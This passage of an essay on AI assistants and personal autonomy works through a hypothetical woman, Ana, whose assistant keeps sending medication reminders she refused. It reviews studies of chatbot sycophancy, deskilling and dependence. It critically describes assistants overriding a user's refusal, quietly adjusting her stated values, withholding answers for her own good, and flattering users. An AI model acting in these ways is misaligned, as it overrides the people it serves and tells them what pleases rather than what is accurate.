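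Kempt and colleagues are more hopeful about support, arguing that machines can join the relationships that sustain a person's autonomy, especially when her human relationships are failing her. They imagine a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is leaning towards an abortion and can't tell her family or most of her friends. A chatbot could help her think about what she wants, plan her finances and find a clinic. In version (b), where Ana defers to her husband, an assistant could likewise let her think about the drug without him.

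They use decision theory to explain what good support looks like. In their example, someone choosing health insurance puts her chance of health problems at 20 per cent, and gives each outcome a number for how much she would like it. The three options then score as follows:

- No insurance is worth 0 if she falls ill and 10 if she stays well, so it scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- The basic plan is worth 4 or 5, so it scores 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.8.
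- The premium plan is worth 6 or 3, so it scores 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6.

She goes without insurance. On their account, a machine supports her autonomy if it helps her fill in these numbers, but not if it removes options or uses rewards and penalties to change what those options are worth to her. Suppose it shows her that her chance of illness is really 60 per cent. The premium plan then scores 4.8, against 4.4 for the basic plan and 4 for no insurance, so she would change her mind because of her own values and a better estimate.

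But Kempt and colleagues also want machines to correct people's habit of giving too little weight to the future, which means changing the numbers that stand for what someone cares about. If the assistant decided that she was too fond of having money now and cut the 10 to 5, going without insurance would score 4 and the basic plan would win, even though her chance of illness was still 20 per cent. They would accept this if the corrected numbers represented her underlying values more faithfully, but someone has to judge whether they do. An assistant can inform Ana that her yearly risk of a stroke is 5 in 100, but it begins to decide for her if it also lowers the value of her workshop because it is sure she will care less about chairs at 78.

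### What a stored record shows

Maternalism, in Specker Sullivan and Niker's sense, depends on mutual trust and knowledge of the other person, and can't justify reminders that Ana has refused. But assistants do many small things that nobody has asked for or refused, such as moving an appointment that clashes with a timber delivery. A ten-year record might seem to provide the knowledge these actions require, and may well predict Ana's choices better than her husband could.

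The record is least reliable in version (c), where it consists largely of Ana tapping "yes" to the assistant's suggestions. If the assistant inferred from those taps that she values medical caution, it would be treating its own past advice as evidence about her. Manzini and colleagues warn that clicks and ratings are a poor guide to people's deeper needs and goals. Alberts and colleagues suggest that a system should show its user, in plain words, what it has inferred about her so that she can dispute it, which would help Ana if she read the list.

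Trust is harder to provide than knowledge. Ana can rely on her assistant, but it has nothing at stake in the relationship. Manzini and colleagues point out that her disappointment or anger can't affect it. Kempt and colleagues conclude that a machine without interests of its own isn't fully trustworthy. The company behind the assistant does have interests and can betray her trust, but it doesn't know her the way Susan, Hirsch's oncologist, knows her patient. So maternalism does little to justify an assistant acting on a guess, and the assistant should usually ask.

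### Approval from a system whose makers trained it to win approval

Kittay thinks that help becomes care only when the person takes it up, and Ana might approve of everything her assistant does. But developers commonly train such systems by having people rate their answers, then making the highly rated kinds more likely. Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that large language models tend to repeat back the answer a user prefers, a tendency called sycophancy. Ana's approval therefore shows that the training worked, but may not show that the assistant has met any of her needs. Her tap would look the same if she welcomed a good suggestion.

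A study of advance care planning, in which people record the treatments they would want if they could no longer decide, shows how hard it is to tell the difference. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train an AI agent to speak for them. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each participant told it what they valued and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and chose in each whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after choosing.

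Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 per cent). In 56 of the 65, it had recommended what they had just chosen. In the other nine, it had recommended the opposite, and they accepted its reasoning afterwards. The agent therefore contradicted participants in 19 cases, and they accepted its view in almost half of them.

One woman said that the agent gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". A relational theorist would welcome this, since Keller thought a friend could help someone in this way. Another participant complained that the agent was "very agreeable" and wished it had been more critical. In the nine participant-and-scenario pairs, people may have learned something, or they may have deferred to a fluent paragraph. Researchers could better tell which by also showing each participant an equally fluent argument for the original choice and counting how many changed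 back.

In *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, a later paper that draws on this study, Sim and Choo (2026) report that participants were wary of systems that seemed to "improve" their stated wishes. Participants asked whether the agent would make *their* decision or the *right* decision, a question very close to the Kantian's distinction. The distinction matters for one participant, a widow who chose resuscitation in most of the scenarios. She knew that it seldom works, but she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried. An agent that considered only what the treatment would do for her would have misjudged what she wanted.

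The wariness is good evidence that people can see the difference between representing them and correcting them. But the nine changes of mind suggest they may not object when a correction comes with persuasive reasons. Both findings come from a small group of people who each used the agent in a single session about imagined illnesses. The agent used only the latest round of answers, so the study can't show what a long memory would add.

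### Who answers to Ana

If Ana's daughter ignored her refusal, Ana could be angry with her and ask for an apology. Kempt and colleagues say nobody can blame a machine this way. Alberts and colleagues think a system should express regret only if it will behave differently afterwards. An assistant that apologised for the reminders and then resumed them in the spring would insult her twice.

The complaint therefore has to go to the company. Manzini and colleagues note that companies can make decisions that affect users deeply while facing few comparable consequences. They imagine a visually impaired person who turns down a programme that would help her get around the city because she expects her assistant to keep guiding her. If the company discontinued the assistant, she would have neither. When the company behind the companion app Replika removed some features in 2023, some users felt they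 had lost their best friend. Manzini and colleagues think companies whose users depend on them this much take on duties like those of doctors and therapists. In their view, these companies should find out what their users need, bring in experts where necessary, and limit the harm if they withdraw the service.

A company could do all this for its users in general and still not answer Ana. On Darwall's view, she has a complaint of her own, and a better policy next year wouldn't settle it. Sim and Choo ask designers to keep responsibility traceable among patients, relatives, clinicians and developers. For Ana, this might mean a log showing that she switched the reminders off in March and that a software update switched them back on in April. It might also mean that a named person at the company has to reply to her. Tang and Green's small local systems might make such a person easier to find.

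### The case for each verdict

Someone who thinks the charge fails can point out that an assistant could respect Ana more reliably than her daughter does. Its makers could ensure that a competent adult's "stop" ends the reminders whatever the risk. Her will would then be structurally decisive in Groll's sense, because the assistant wouldn't weigh it against her welfare. Outsiders could check this by raising the risk in her records from 5 to 20 in 100 and seeing whether the reminders came back, a test nobody can run on a daughter. A simple switch in the calendar software would be a safer way to stop the reminders than a trained tendency in the model that writes them. The assistant could still tell her both risks when she first raised the subject and offer to go through the decision with her. It wouldn't love her, but in version (a) Ana has a daughter who does, and she only wants the software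 to stop reminding her.

Someone who thinks the charge holds will point out that the company decides what counts as a reminder, who counts as competent and how much danger justifies an exception. It might rule that a weekly message about "heart health" isn't a reminder, or that anyone over 65 who stops an anticoagulant must first pass a test of her understanding. Ana can argue about such things with her daughter, but not with a default setting. With a single update, the company could also do to a million people what an anxious daughter does to her mother. And in version (c), the company could cite a habit that its own product encouraged as a reason to doubt Ana's request. Christman's argument about the aid worker suggests that this should give the company no authority over her.

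The first case is stronger on the reminders themselves. An assistant doesn't have to override a refusal to be caring, and a switch that turns the reminders off is easy to build. The second case is right that the company keeps a great deal of power over what Ana's refusal covers, even with a switch. A switch also does little for her in version (c). The reminders would stop at once, as they should, but the next morning she would go back to tapping "yes" to everything else.

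## 2023 to 2026: do assistants build or weaken the skills of choosing?

Version (c) of Ana's case assumes that years of using an assistant can weaken a person's habit of weighing things up. Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments that bear on this factual claim, though mostly indirectly.

Some of these experiments measure skill at a task, such as adding fractions or writing code, once the assistant is gone. Others measure reliance, meaning how often people turn to the assistant and how much they leave to it. Nearly all the evidence is of these two kinds. But the skill that matters most for Ana is deciding what she wants, which is central to what Meyers called autonomy competence. Someone who can't do long division and always uses a calculator may still know exactly what they want to spend their money on.

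### What people can do once the assistant is gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Some practised maths with only their books and notes, some with a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with GPT Tutor, a version told to give hints and not answers. All then took an exam without help. The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. But in the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only books and notes, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as them.

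An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the exam marks behind these percentages. The book group averaged 32 out of 100, and using the plain chatbot lowered marks by about 5 points. Students who used it didn't think they had learned less. The chatbot got only about half the practice problems right, but Bastani and colleagues think it did harm mainly because students asked it for answers instead of working through the problems. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so its hints may not explain the whole difference between the two chatbots.

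*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people solved fewer problems on their own after using an AI assistant. The researchers gave the assistant the solutions, so wrong answers from it can't explain the result. In the first experiment, 354 Americans worked on fractions, some of them with GPT-5. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. The gap probably exaggerates the assistant's effect, because the researchers excluded people who did badly on the first 12 problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by using the AI. In a second experiment, with 667 people and a test beforehand, the gap was smaller. AI users solved 71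 per cent and the others 77 per cent, with no significant difference in skipping.

In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. According to a summary by the AI company Anthropic, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67 per cent. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

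How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints. But the participants chose these approaches themselves, and the keener ones may have been more likely to ask for hints.

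Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on a test taken without it, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them.

Many students probably use chatbots to save time. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, examined ten years of records from an online maths course. The time college students spent on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9 per cent in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared.

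These studies are mostly about people learning something new, whereas Ana may be losing an ability she once had. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After months of working with AI, they found fewer suspicious growths without it than they had before. Liu and colleagues count this as correlational evidence, so something else that changed during those months may explain the drop.

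### Reliance, flattery and handing over decisions

People may know that they rely on an assistant too much and carry on anyway. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week trial in which more than 200 chess students trained on an app that gave everyone automatic tips. Some, chosen at random, could also press a help button, which revealed the solution, according to the *Research platform overview*. Players without the button improved by 64 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for players with it. Players with the button used it about 5 times a game in the first week and 11 times in the last, although they knew they were overusing it.

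Flattery is closer to Ana's problem, because it can change how people judge their own lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real past quarrel with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues reports that the flattered group rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The experiment measured one judgment straight after one conversation, so it can't show whether people would judge their next quarrel worse on their own.

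Longer trials have mostly looked at people's social lives and moods, which could change independently of their ability to make decisions. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,400 Americans had either no AI or 12 advice sessions over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant. After flattery, talking to other people came to feel harder and less rewarding. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measures loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In the month-long trial for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with its users cheered them up briefly but didn't improve their wellbeing. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion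 Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that earlier research linking longer chats to more loneliness and dependence had no comparison group.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for people handing over decisions. It used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over a moral judgment or an action that depended on their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships or health. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Yet users rated the riskier conversations more favorably than usual, so a company that trains its assistant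 on such ratings may encourage such conversations.

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a loss of control. A sailor who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars still decides where she goes. Likewise, it does Ana no harm to forget how to book an appointment online, but it matters if she can no longer weigh a stroke against her workshop. The study can't show whether anyone has lost that ability, because the researchers rated conversations one at a time. They might have missed Ana's habit, since each of her taps looks harmless on its own.

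*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests assistants instead of people. It uses simulated requests to check six kinds of behaviour relevant to users' control over their lives, and it found that assistants gave low to moderate support for that control. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding manipulation of users' values. A company could therefore advertise an assistant's high total score even if the assistant did poorly on what matters most to Ana.

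### Which of Meyers's skills have researchers measured?

The table sets the nearest findings beside Meyers's seven skills. An empty cell means that none of these studies measured anything close.

| Skill | Measured on a task | Measured on a personal matter |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection | Bastani and colleagues: students with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less | |
| Communication | Shen and Tamkin: programmers who asked about concepts did better than those who asked only for code | *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*: talking to people felt harder after flattering advice |
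| Memory | | |
| Imagination | Maier and colleagues cite a study in which people were less creative on their own after AI had helped them | |
| Analysis and reasoning | Liu and colleagues: people solved fewer problems after losing the AI | Cheng and colleagues: flattered people were surer that they had been in the right |
| Self-nurture | | |
| Volition | INSEAD Knowledge: players pressed the help button more and more, though they knew it held them back | |

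Even the filled cells are loose matches. Meyers used "introspection" to mean noticing what you feel and want, which is different from guessing your exam mark. Participants in Sim and colleagues' study of advance care planning used an AI agent to put their wishes into words, but nobody tested whether they had become better at doing so without it.

Researchers could fill in the right-hand column by adapting Liu and colleagues' method. For six months, one group would use an assistant when making choices about money, health and free time, and another group would make such choices without one. Everyone would then make a new choice without an assistant. The researchers could count the options people thought of, see whether they gave way when they heard what somebody else preferred, and ask three months later whether they stood by their choice. Scoring these choices would be harder than marking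 fractions, because two people could decide equally well and choose differently.

Until someone runs such a trial, the claim that assistants weaken the skills of choosing is plausible but unproven. It is plausible because these skills also seem to need practice, which an assistant can take away. But people make hundreds of small choices a week, and someone who leaves her diet to an assistant may still get enough practice from choices at work and in her family.

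### Designs meant to build skill

Teachers have long had to choose between helping a learner and holding back so that she learns more, a choice that *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) calls the assistance dilemma. Designers of AI systems have borrowed several methods from teachers.

GPT Tutor gave students hints before answers. This prevented the harm that the plain chatbot did, but students learned no more than they did from books. In British classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found that an AI tutor corrected pupils' misconceptions as well as human tutors did, though the trial didn't measure long-term learning. Maier and colleagues point out that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them depend on the system more, and that other learners find ways to get the answers anyway.

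Assistants could ask for the user's own view before helping. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites a review of 64 studies in which asking learners to explain their reasoning moderately improved their learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people used AI more when help was cheaper, and those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. The paper recommends that assistants encourage a first attempt before they help.

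Parents and driving instructors often reduce their help over time, but the trials above either kept the help constant or removed it all at once. They therefore don't show how quickly an assistant should withdraw its help, or whether the skill would last.

**Feedback on how the person uses the assistant.** In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, 704 people in Britain practised fractions and then took a test. Most practised with an assistant that gave the full answer whenever they asked for it. Some also got a short message after each problem about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. Those given the assistant and only these messages asked for the answer on 13 per cent of the practice problems and scored 67 per cent on the test. Those given the assistant alone asked on 18 per cent and scored 62 per cent, while a group without AI scored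 65 per cent.

The messages therefore seem to have helped without denying anybody anything, but the gain is uncertain. Across everyone who got messages, the odds of a right answer on the test were about 1.5 times as high, but the margin of error runs from slightly below 1 to 2.3, a range that includes no effect. The messages also didn't make people better at predicting their own scores. Similarly, *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a system that coaches people in when to ask for help. Its users said they had benefited, but their ratings of their own self-regulation changed no more than those of the comparison group.

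### Ana practises deciding

Suppose Ana's assistant combines these methods. In version (c), where she no longer weighs such things, she tells it to stop the reminders, and it stops them at once. It then offers, only once, to spend twelve weeks asking what she thinks before it suggests anything about her health. She can end this whenever she likes, and she says she'll try it.

1. In the first month, a blood test clashes with a delivery of oak. The assistant used to propose a new date for the test, and Ana would tap "yes". Now it shows her both appointments and asks which she would rather keep. She says the oak. It asks what she would lose by having the test a week later, and she realises that she doesn't know what the test is for. She asks, and it tells her.
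2. In the second month, it stops listing the considerations for her. When her doctor suggests a low-salt diet, it asks what she would want to know before deciding. She thinks of her blood pressure but forgets that she eats with her husband every evening. It gives her a hint, by asking who else the diet would affect.
3. In the third month, it says nothing until she has made up her mind, and then only corrects mistakes about facts. On Sundays, it tells her how many decisions she made herself that week and how many she left to it.

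During these weeks Ana is off the drug, which adds about 7 in 1,000 to her risk of a stroke. The assistant should tell her this at the start, because she may prefer to practise on the decision about the drug first and leave the diet for later. When she makes that decision, she would have to weigh the 3 strokes in 100 a year against her mornings in the workshop, which she has avoided doing so far. She might go back on the drug or stay off it. If the assistant's makers counted only her return to the drug as success, the twelve weeks would serve the same purpose as a reminder to take it, only more slowly.

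No trial has tested this programme. The studies of fractions and essays give some reason to expect that it would make Ana better at weighing things up, but no reason to expect that it would help her stand up to her husband.

### Is this paternalistic too?

If Ana asks which appointment to keep and the assistant answers with a question because that is better for her, it is acting against her wishes for her own good. The Kantian objection seems to apply here as it did to the reminders.

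Ana pays for an assistant that answers her questions, and one that passes off a vague hint as the best it can do is also deceiving her. This makes it harder to defend the assistant by saying that refusing to help someone is different from overriding her. Kant's rule would let a man refuse his brother money for a motorcycle, but that man is free to keep his own money, and he tells his brother that he is refusing.

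The INSEAD article nevertheless advises companies to "resist the urge to give users unlimited control". This is reasonable in a school, where teachers have the authority to set exercises and pupils are there to learn. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring system for disadvantaged students that never supplies answers, and students who joined for the mentoring have little reason to object. Liu and colleagues model a good helper on a mentor who holds back help after noticing that a student has stopped learning. But unlike that student, who came to be taught, Ana only wanted someone to sort out her calendar.

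Even using Maier and colleagues' gentler method could wrong her. Their messages withhold nothing, but a daily comment on how much she relies on her assistant is a kind of reminder. If she asks for the comments to stop and they continue, she has the same complaint as before.

Consent given beforehand can answer the objection. Suppose a chess player knows that she will press the help button whenever a game gets hard, and asks the app to hide it for the season. The app is then following her plan, not replacing her judgment with its own. She might also ask it to wait a day before restoring the button if she changes her mind. That delay seems acceptable, because she chose it and can still get the button back. But the app must not keep the button hidden all season if she keeps asking for it, because she can withdraw her instruction, just as Ana could withdraw hers about the reminders. Ana should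 never have to wait for information that affects her safety. If she asks for her stroke risk, the assistant should tell her at once.

In version (c), Ana's consent is also doubtful, because she agrees to almost everything. If the assistant offers the twelve-week programme on a screen with a "yes" button, her tap is no better evidence of consent than the tap that used to approve her diet. The makers could ask her to choose which decisions the programme covers and say in her own words what she hopes to get from it. They could also have it end after twelve weeks unless she asks for more. These steps would require more from her than a tap, though they wouldn't guarantee that she had thought about it.

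A setting that Ana can change protects her even if she consented carelessly, as long as she can find it, it works immediately and she loses nothing else by using it. In the chess trial, though, players who could get help whenever they liked improved less than half as much as those who could not, so this freedom may mean that Ana learns less. A Kantian would accept that because Ana has the authority to stay out of practice, just as she has the authority to risk a stroke, while a care ethicist might be more troubled by it.

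The drawback may be smaller if the setting changes only what the assistant does first. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the assistant began with guidance and gave full answers only on request. Among people who had this assistant available without messages or rewards, fewer than 40 per cent ever requested a full answer, and the group as a whole did not do significantly worse on the test than people without AI. An assistant could likewise ask Ana for her view first and give its own as soon as she asks for it. If she turns the questions off after a week and goes back to tapping "yes", it may tell her once what she has switched off, and should then do as she asks.
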